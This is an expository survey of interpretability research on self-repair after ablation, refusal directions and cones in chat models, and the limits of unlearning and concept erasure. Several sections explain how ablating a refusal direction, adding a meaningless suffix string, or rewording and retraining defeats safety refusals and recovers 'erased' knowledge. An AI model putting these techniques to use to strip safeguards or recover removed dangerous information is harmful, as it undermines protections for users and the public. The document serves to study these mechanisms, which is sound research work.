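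The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked in the top ten in more than 16% of cases. An engineer therefore couldn't prevent this kind of self-repair by finding a few neurons on one prompt and disabling them on every prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a possibility closer to one head taking over from another. In their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer refines it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done, which suppresses later heads that would otherwise do it. If researchers ablate the first head, that signal is missing and a later head does the job.

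Some evidence supports this. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small sometimes copy names in ordinary text, even without ablation. They also start copying names if researchers feed them the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every component. Rushing and Nanda report informally that induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair. This agrees with the copying experiments, in which models that lost their token-copying heads could no longer copy random tokens.

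### An opposition that exists before the edit

An ablation compares a model with and without a component. If a later component contributes more after the ablation, this comparison can't show whether that later component switched on when the signal disappeared or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies the signal in steps to distinguish these cases.

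In one study, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, a core of one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct verdict by 53 to 57%.

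The dose, λ, measures how much of the core's signal remains. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, λ = 1 means leaving the activation at 5. At λ = 0 it is 3, which favours neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it is 1, the value for the opposite verdict. Any activation v has a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own, or 1 − 5 = −4. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives λ = 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5. This pushes the neuron past its value for a false statement instead of deleting the signal. On the false statement Δ is 4, so the same ablation gives λ = 1.5 and strengthens the signal. Mean ablation and resample ablation also give doses that depend on the data, which may be one reason self-repair looks noisy.

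At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the model's margin fell. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution, and a negative value means that the component works against the correct verdict. "Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the component responds to the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the formula gives:

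| Dose λ | Signal from the core | Calculation | Contribution E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct verdict, as in the unedited model | 0.5 − 1.5 × 1 | −1.0 |
| 0 | neither verdict | 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | opposite verdict | 0.5 − 1.5 × (−1) | +2.0 |

The component's own and γ are the same in every row, so the component itself does not change when λ is set to 0. In the unedited model, it already supports the correct verdict with 0.5 and opposes it with 1.5. Removing the core's signal removes the opposition and leaves the support. A researcher who compares only the unedited model with the model at λ = 0 sees the component's net effect rise by 1.5, from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and could mistake this for a backup switching on.

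### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test from the models' weights alone. Most were single MLP neurons, and others were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. Each component adds its output to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so the researchers call the components directions. They selected directions whose footprint contained words related to truth or falsity, such as "lie" or "genuine", in any language.

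The core could influence 81 of these. In 68, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, and the typical error was at most 9% of a direction's full range of response.

The measured contributions rose steadily as the core's signal weakened, rather than staying flat and then jumping as they would with a switch. McGrath and colleagues had illustrated self-repair with such a switch, a simple formula in which a later component adds nothing while the original signal is intact and supplies all of it when the signal changes.

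The weights also partly predicted which components would respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core adds to the residual stream with the vectors that each later component uses to read it. The better the two matched, the larger γ tended to be in absolute value, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all four models (1 would mean identical rankings). This evidence is indirect, because the match predicted the size of a component's contribution in the unedited model about as well.

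In the dose experiment on GPT-2 Small, the intervention could reach ten heads in the name-copying circuit. Seven of them responded linearly to the dose, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup was the release of an opposition already active in the unedited model. The other three heads did not respond linearly, so the conclusion may not cover the whole circuit.

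The measurements also imply that removing the core's signal would leave a prominent counterweight in each of two models still opposing the correct verdict, though less strongly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most prominent counterweight contributed −5.7 in the unedited model, summed over true and false statements, and about −1.0 at λ = −1. The line between these values gives about −3.4 at λ = 0, where the signal is absent. This counterweight supported the correct verdict only when the researchers pushed the core well beyond its normal range. A prominent counterweight in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +1.1 over the same range of λ, which implies about −0.5 at λ = 0. The invented component in the table, with its own support of 0.5, is a more helpful backup than either.

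The law comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it holds when a model writes longer text. They selected the directions for their readable footprints, so the counts of 52 counterweights and 16 relays don't give the ratio for a whole model. The two test doses lay between doses they had used for fitting, so the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The response levels off beyond λ = −1. The lines also needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With one shared value, the law failed to predict the new doses in Mistral-7B.

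The two groups of researchers also disagree about how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it, while Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal of one or two neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced whole attention heads and measured against the heads' direct effect.

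### What is left of the word "rerouting"

An ablated model's weights stay fixed during the run, so it can't build a new path when an edit closes the old one, although the word "rerouting" suggests that it does. Each remaining component follows the same rule as before, and its output changes only because its input does. This differs from a pruned model relearning a concept in further training, which changes the weights.

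An ablation can still recruit a component, in the sense that the component's contribution can change a great deal. Layer 20 of the Chinchilla model, for example, raised the score of the answer more after the ablation than before. According to the dose law, such changes arise from couplings that were already active, but this is well supported only for the components that Ahmad and colleagues selected. Other components could still behave like switches, possibly including refusal features that seem dormant until an ablation.

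The larger difficulty in using the self-repair studies to explain paraphrase is that they measured the score of one expected answer ("Mary", the name of a sport, the next token of a text, or "true" and "false"). Repair of this kind pushes the model back towards the original word. If it were complete, a model without its lighthouse signal would still write "lighthouse". Repair would lead to a paraphrase only if it restored the meaning for later layers to use while the word itself stayed suppressed. McGrath and colleagues raised this possibility when they asked whether later layers also replace the features that an ablated layer would have supplied, but they left the question open.

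The copying experiments did produce paraphrases, and the path that carried the meaning in those experiments was already in use. They are the stronger reason to expect that a model that loses one way of producing a word may still express the word's meaning in other ways, if the edit leaves a working source of that meaning.

Researchers could test which explanation applies to the lighthouse sentence by running the model once without the edit and recording the output of every later component. They would then apply the edit while holding those outputs at their recorded values. If "tower" was still the most likely next word, changes in the later components would not be needed to explain it. If "tower" was the most likely word only when the later components could change, those changes would be part of the cause. The recorded values apply only to the same text, so after the first new word the researchers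 would have to record them again with "tower" added to the prompt.

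## Refusal: one direction, several directions, or several stages

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, usually with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Refusal is the best-studied behaviour that researchers try to switch off by editing activations. It leaves plenty of room for paraphrase because a model can decline by apologising, changing the subject or explaining why the request is a bad idea. Refusal also depends on an earlier judgement that the request is harmful, so an edit may affect that judgement, the decision to decline or only the wording.

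### What the single-direction result claims

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and selected the direction that best controlled refusal. They claim this direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

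Ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token position largely disabled refusal, so the direction is necessary in that sense. Without the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The direction is also sufficient in the sense that adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

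Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Because this would miss a refusal in unusual words, they also had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. On that kind of measure, the edited Llama-2 models gave far fewer harmful answers with their standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, than without it. Something other than the ablated direction must have kept those answers safe.

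Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that the direction is the only one. They warn that other models may differ, and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The yoga answer fits that suggestion, since the model gave danger as its reason. Their method could not separate harm from refusal, because the models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

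### Why "necessary and sufficient" does not mean "only"

If one direction carries the judgement of harm and another carries the resulting decision to decline, both could pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency that Arditi and colleagues used. In the same way, removing any domino from a row keeps the last from falling, and pushing any one makes the last fall.

If the model had a complete spare copy of the refusal signal that the ablation missed, it would keep refusing. The single-direction result is therefore evidence against such a copy, but it doesn't rule out copies that the ablation removes together. Suppose a harmful request shifts two entries of the residual stream, one for each copy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The mean difference is then (1, 1), and ablating that direction removes both copies.

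### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal instead of computing them from averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it stop the model from refusing harmful requests while changing its responses to harmless ones very little.

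They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, this is a quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions worked poorly as the cones grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more room (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

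A single mechanism can produce a cone, even though a cone contains infinitely many directions. Suppose a component adds the two entries from the last example and triggers a refusal if the total is above 1.2.

| Ablated direction | What remains of (1, 1) | Total | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 2 | yes |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | no |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.04 | no |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 1) | 2 | yes |

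Ablating any direction between the two axes brings the total to 1 or less, which stops the refusal. Adding enough of any of these directions to (0, 0) triggers a refusal. The direction in the last row has a negative entry, lies outside the cone and has no effect. Yet a single component determines whether this toy model refuses, so to show that refusal has several mechanisms, researchers need to show that some of the directions work independently.

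### When two directions are independent

If directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at the point of the edit. But a later MLP layer may read v and write along r, and then ablating v also weakens the component along r after that layer.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, then tracked both directions across the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

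They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r)

and the same holds with r and v exchanged. Here h is the activation at that layer, and the ablation also applies at all earlier layers, so the comparison includes any indirect effect that has built up on the way.

They found several refusal directions that roughly met this criterion relative to one another and to the mean difference. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, though directions found later had less effect. When they ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each added direction, exceeded that of the mean difference alone once there were four, and then levelled off. Combining mean-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain, as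 one would expect if they were the same signal at successive layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms, but the independent directions they found could also be separate inputs to one decision. Their criterion measures how strongly each direction is present, not which components read it. In the toy model, removing (1, 0) leaves the amount along (0, 1) unchanged, even though one component reads both. The joint ablation does suggest that the independent directions contribute differently, but that evidence comes from a single small model. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

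### Different reasons for declining

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete or assume the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy. The other five covered incomplete or unanswerable questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

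Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. At the highest strengths the models refused nearly everything, which would hide some differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths.

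Removing directions had less uniform effects. Models with the safety direction ablated still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. This suggests that refusal has a shared component plus others specific to each reason for refusing. An analysis with sparse autoencoders likewise found a core of shared features and a long tail of specialised ones. The size of the safety direction's effect is unclear. According to the text of the paper, ablating it made safety refusals collapse, but on a pool of requests from all categories it changed only 1.8% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals.

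### Features that wake after an ablation

The most direct evidence for a reserve would be a refusal signal that appears only after the usual one is removed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report such signals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a set of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turned the refusal into compliance. Together, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

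In Gemma, 1,656 of the features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them, as were 77 in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which the edit worked fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so removing the active features must have made some of the inactive ones active, and these then helped to preserve the refusal.

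It is less clear that the inactive features are a reserve for detecting harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the model's standard formatting tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. Attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at that marker can't depend on the request that follows. A feature that becomes active there may support refusal in general, but its activation there can't be a response to harm in the request.

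The evidence from Gemma is better. Gemma's features were active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity on the opening marker. When the researchers forced such features to be active during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful if the forcing was weak and refused to discuss it if the forcing was stronger. The same test on Llama produced only stray uses of the word "no".

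Prakash and colleagues also removed the same number of active features, chosen at random. Llama then complied with no prompts and Gemma with five, so the features they had found clearly mattered. They didn't report how many unrelated features become active after an ablation of that size, which would show whether the effect is specific to refusal. In the follow-up analysis, they say they discarded prompts on which removing the inactive features alone had no effect, which is puzzling because removing inactive features should never have an effect.

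"Dormant" may also be the wrong word for some of these features. An autoencoder sets a feature to zero until the feature's input passes a threshold. If a counterweight weakens smoothly, as in the dose experiments, the input may rise smoothly too, but the feature will still seem to switch on suddenly.

In Llama, some of the refusal features appear to form a chain. In a further search, Prakash and colleagues found a group of features whose removal switched off 12% of the active features in the original sets and reduced the activity of the rest by 81% on average. In Gemma, removing the corresponding group switched off only 3% and left the others unchanged, which they interpret as a sign of several computational paths.

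### Judging a request and declining it

To separate a model's judgement of harm from its decision to refuse, researchers need cases where the two differ, such as harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, and showed that the two have separable effects. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), a model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. Joad and colleagues cite two more studies with similar conclusions. Zhang and Sun (2026) found distinct directions for detecting harm and for refusing, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

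Arditi and colleagues observed how the link between the two can break. They added a meaningless string to harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B would normally refuse. At the last token, the refusal signal fell to about its level for harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to this signal normally attend to the request, but they attended mostly to the string when it was present, so less information about the request reached the position where the answer begins.

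By contrast, Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if the model still represents the request as harmful at the request itself, but the signal to refuse no longer reaches the end of the prompt. However, the results come from different studies, and Arditi and colleagues analysed only one string in one model.

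### A refusal that returned later in the answer

Of the refusal experiments, Dang and Ngo's comes closest to showing paraphrase. Their edit after the last layer amounts to lowering the scores of certain words. When they applied the centred version of this edit to Gemma-2-9B, the usual opening of a refusal disappeared. But in 116 of 240 answers to harmful requests, the model deflected later in the answer. A typical answer began "Here's the thing" and went on to say that the requested act was harmful.

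Anyone reading such an answer would still understand it as a refusal, even without the usual words. The edit had also weakened by that point, because the cosine that sets its strength fell from 0.27 at the first word of the answer to between 0.09 and 0.13 after that.

To explain the deflections, Dang and Ngo looked for a second direction by comparing activations from answers that deflected with those from answers that complied. Its footprint included words such as "ethical" and "harm", and it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.20. Ablating it alone barely changed how often the model complied. Switching between the two directions as the answer progressed had about the same effect as ablating the refusal direction alone.

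They conclude that no single direction carries this second stage, but their tests support only the narrower claim that none of the directions they tried after the last layer did. A direction at an earlier layer might still carry it.

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently under the same edit. In many of the answers that changed from refusal to compliance, the model still expressed reservations about the request in an opening disclaimer, but then did what the user had asked.

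### Duplicates, repeated decisions or a surviving judgement

The deflections in Gemma-2-9B can be explained without a second copy of the refusal signal, because an edit after the last layer doesn't change how the model processes the request. While the model wrote its answer, its attention heads could still read any judgement of harm it had formed.

Preventing a refusal at the first word also doesn't prevent one in the second sentence. The judgement of harm persists and can affect each new sentence, so successive decisions and an untouched judgement are parts of the same explanation. The disclaimers in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation too, although there the judgement led to a warning instead of a refusal.

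The phrase "Here's the thing" may also have contributed to the deflections. It often introduces an objection in English, so a model that has just written it may be likely to object whatever the request. Researchers could check this by starting the unedited model's answers to harmless requests with the same phrase. If objections rarely followed, the phrase alone would not explain the deflections, and the surviving judgement would be the more likely cause.

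Duplicate storage could still explain the results of edits that cover every layer. It is consistent with both the growing effect of joint ablation and the features that become active in Gemma-2-2B. However, joint ablation could also have a growing effect because it removes separate inputs to one decision, and the features could become active because the edit removed something that was already suppressing them. All-layer edits are also harder to interpret because the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests mixes harm with refusal. If a model stops refusing after this difference is ablated, it may have lost some of its ability to recognise harm, its tendency to act on that recognition, or both.

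## What this means for removing knowledge by editing directions

A model that stops stating a fact after an edit may still contain it, just as a model that stops refusing harmful requests may still represent them as harmful. Developers may want to delete private data, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions, but researchers can test deletion methods on harmless facts about lighthouses, golf or invented authors.

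### Three goals and their tests

"Removal" can mean that a model does not state the knowledge, cannot use it, or cannot quickly relearn it, and each of these goals needs its own test.

| Goal | Test | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not state it | Direct questions | "What is a lighthouse?" | The model may answer if someone words the question differently |
| The model cannot use it | Reworded, indirect and translated questions | "What should a captain look for near rocks at night?" | Some other question may draw the knowledge out |
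| The model cannot quickly relearn it | Brief retraining on related text, then the same questions | Train on an article about harbours, then ask which lens a lighthouse uses | Longer or different training may bring the knowledge back |

The right goal for a developer depends on what access outsiders have to the model. They can retrain it if the company publishes the weights, but not if they can only send it messages.

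The second goal covers inference as well as rewording. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) contrasts superficial unlearning with deep unlearning, which requires that the model can't infer a removed fact from the facts it retains. For example, after a writer's country of birth is removed, the model can still infer it if it retains the fact that she was born in Kuwait City.

The retraining test is easy to misread, because training on the deleted facts can teach them even to a model with no trace of them. Researchers can avoid this by retraining on text that leaves out the answers. Any correct answer must then come from what remained in the model after the edit, unless it was a lucky guess or can be inferred from the text. They can also retrain on the deleted facts and check whether the edited model learns them faster than a model that was never trained on them.

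### French that the model understands but does not write

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output. The model could still understand French, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up. The paper concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

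However, languages may be an unusually easy case. A multilingual model has to write each answer in some language, so it may well have a signal that selects the language and does little else. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of two Gemma models switched the output language with up to 90% success. Ablating a signal like this changes which language the model uses. A model has no obvious need for a similar switch to control its facts about lighthouses, so we can't infer from the French result how much an edit to a lighthouse feature would remove.

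Feature edits also can't reach what the autoencoder fails to capture. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures how much it does capture as

fidelity = 1 − |ĥ − h| / |h|

where h is the activation and ĥ is the version rebuilt from features. If h has length 10 and the error has length 2, the fidelity is 0.8. Researchers who edit features often add the error back afterwards to avoid unrelated damage. Any information about the concept in that part then survives, however many features they ablate.

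### Asking in other words

Image generators provide some of the clearest figures on the difference between naming a concept and describing it. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They prompted for everyday objects by name, by synonym and by description. The long description of a dog, for example, mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. A classifier then checked whether the object appeared in the picture.

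The erasure score is the percentage of pictures without the object. One method, MACE, scored 98.6 when the prompt named the object but only 70.5 when the prompt described it at length. The unedited model also fails to draw some objects from a description, so it has to be the baseline. The table below converts the scores into how often the object appeared.

| Prompt | Unedited model | After MACE | After MACE, as a share of the unedited rate |
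|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Synonym or alias | 59.1% | 9.5% | 16% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 23.6% | 33% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% |

MACE changes the weights through which the prompt influences the picture, so that the target concept leads to an unrelated one. It seems to have broken the link from the concept's name to the picture much more thoroughly than the links from other wordings.

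The 38% may overstate how much of the concept survived, because a long description supplies some of the concept. A generator with no concept of a dog might still draw something doglike if the prompt mentions a wagging tail.

The baseline matters even more for celebrities. The unedited model could rarely draw a particular person from a long description, so it already scored 92.5, compared with 97.6 for MACE.

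Rewording also defeats unlearning in language models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when researchers rephrased a question or translated it into another language. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from certain key words in the question. Without retraining the model or changing its weights, the researchers emphasised those words in the prompt and recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as with a method based on random sampling.

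### What comes back after retraining

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to find and classify names in text, such as those of people and places, then removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to location names. In DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, this reduced the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the data restored it to 0.915. The concept had moved partly to earlier layers, often to neurons that had originally responded to similar concepts.

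The retraining result shows that a badly damaged model can regain an ability, but it is weak evidence that the concept had survived. The retraining used the same kind of labelled examples as the original training, which had taken only three passes. The model may therefore have relearned the task rather than recovered the concept.

The choice of neurons is also doubtful in DistilGPT2, one of the other models. Removing the neurons ranked highest for locations lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking must have missed many neurons the task depended on.

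Yoon and colleagues designed a test that separates recovery from learning. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then applied unlearning to ten of these authors until the model no longer gave their names. One question, for example, asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956. The answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

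They then retrained the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second covered the full names of different authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who was born in Taipei.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on questions about different authors restored forgotten names, while updates on questions about the ten authors themselves restored none, even though those questions contained the names. SCRUB, another unlearning method, removed the names sooner, but retraining brought them back completely.

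This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights after the model stopped producing them, because it could not have learned the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from questions about a writer from Taipei.

Yoon and colleagues trace the failure to the wording of the answers, most of which began with some version of "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made this opening much less likely but had a smaller effect on the probability of the names. Retraining on other authors' names restored the opening, and the model then produced the unlearned names again, which suggests that unlearning had mainly suppressed one way of phrasing the answer.

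One remedy was to have GPT-4o reword the questions about the ten authors before unlearning, so that they no longer shared one form. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, retraining on other authors' names brought back none of the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other 190 authors, with an average score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for the original method. But the test counted only exact full names as recovered, so it would have missed a partial name or a recognisable description.

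*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a comparison with a model that never knew the facts. The researchers retrained Llama 2 models on the forgotten answers from TOFU. Models that had unlearned the answers through gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (a related method) or training to say "I don't know" regained them quickly. A new method slowed the recovery, but a model never trained on those answers learned them more slowly still. This gap suggests that even the new method left some trace.

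Training on unrelated material can also undo an erasure. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased individual logical clauses from networks and found that training on other clauses could bring the erased ones back. Nearly all of the weight change during this training was in the direction that reversed the erasure. One explanation the researchers consider is that related clauses share representations, so improving one also repairs another.

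Some evidence also suggests that unlearning affects more than output. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) measured how closely facts about Harry Potter and US senators were entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, four models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They report that this pattern reversed after unlearning, and argue from a further manipulation that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge. This is compatible with the retraining results, because a method can change how a model stores facts and still leave many of them recoverable.

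### PISCES, the best case for editing directions

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a method that edits concept directions in a model's weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, call it PISCES. It targets the stored vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream when a pattern matches:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to split each stored vector into features.
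2. Compute every feature's footprint and keep the features whose most affected words mostly concern the concept. A person then checks the selection.
3. For each of these features, find the stored vector in which it is most active, and select every vector in which its activity is at least a fraction τ of that maximum.
4. In the selected vectors, set the feature's activity to −μ times the maximum, rebuild the vector, and write it back into the model.

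For example, suppose a golf feature has an activity of 10 in one stored vector, 4 in another and 1 in a third. If τ = 0.3 and μ = 2, the first two vectors qualify, and the feature's activity in both becomes −20. Directional ablation would set it to 0. The third vector stays as it is, because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and many of these errors together would damage the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including golf, baseball and Harry Potter, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 50 open questions about each concept and had another model grade the answers. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and tested general knowledge with MMLU. To test relearning, they deleted any text containing an answer from the concept's Wikipedia article, trained the edited model on the rest and asked the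 questions again.

The published version reports accuracy on the erased concepts as low as 7.7%, and gains over rival methods of up to 31% in specificity and 41% in robustness. The detailed results below come from an earlier version, which reported a robustness gain of up to 38%. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
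|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

ELM, a method by Gandikota and colleagues, trains a model to write like a novice. RMU uses training to change the model's internal representations of the concept, and MEMIT edits individual facts in the weights.

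In Llama, PISCES and RMU were almost indistinguishable before the edited models were retrained on text without the answers. After retraining, the model edited with RMU regained nearly all its original accuracy, and the one edited with PISCES regained about two thirds. If the unedited model had answered 40 of the 50 questions correctly, the model edited with PISCES would answer about 3 before retraining and about 26 after. PISCES therefore removes more knowledge than the other methods, but much of it is still recoverable.

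Some of those 26 answers might be guesses or inferences from the rest of the article. A model that never knew about golf would also gain something from reading about it, and a comparison with such a model would show how much. The open questions mainly test whether the model states correct facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that adversarial prompts had a negligible effect in preliminary tests, but indirect and translated questions would test the second goal more fully.

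The relearning test can be misleading when editing badly damages a model. In Gemma, MEMIT matched PISCES after retraining, but the edited model had lost 62% of its accuracy on similar subjects and 43% on general knowledge. A model this damaged may recover little simply because it can't do much.

PISCES also depends on finding the right features. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well for uranium, which lacked them. Across the 11 concepts, accuracy after the edit tended to be lower when the selected features matched the concept better, with a correlation of −0.72. Feature splitting makes it hard to find a complete set of features, and the method does not edit attention heads, which may also store some of the knowledge.

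### Why removing more directions damages related concepts

The obvious remedy for incomplete removal is to remove more directions, but the directions of related concepts overlap with them. Suppose an edit removes k perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k, and a related concept has the unit direction c. The part of c that remains has length

√(1 − (c·u₁)² − … − (c·u_k)²)

Suppose the direction for castles has a cosine of 0.3 with every removed lighthouse direction. Removing one lighthouse direction leaves the castle direction with 95% of its length, removing four leaves 80%, and removing eight leaves 53%. By contrast, removing eight directions takes away on average only 0.2% of the squared length of a random direction in a stream of 4,096 numbers. A broad test of general knowledge can therefore miss serious damage to neighbouring concepts.

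In the experiments, erasing a concept damaged similar concepts more than unrelated ones. ELM kept 89.3% of Gemma's general knowledge but only 53.9% of its accuracy on similar subjects. An image generator edited with MACE drew the right object for 91.6% of prompts about random other objects, but for only 79.4% when the object resembled the erased one. The unedited model scored about 94% on both. Models edited to erase bicycles, for instance, had trouble drawing motorbikes.

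Larger edits can also damage the model more generally. In the PISCES experiments, the model tended to score lower on MMLU when the researchers had selected more features for a concept, with a correlation of −0.64. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors from rebuilding the vectors.

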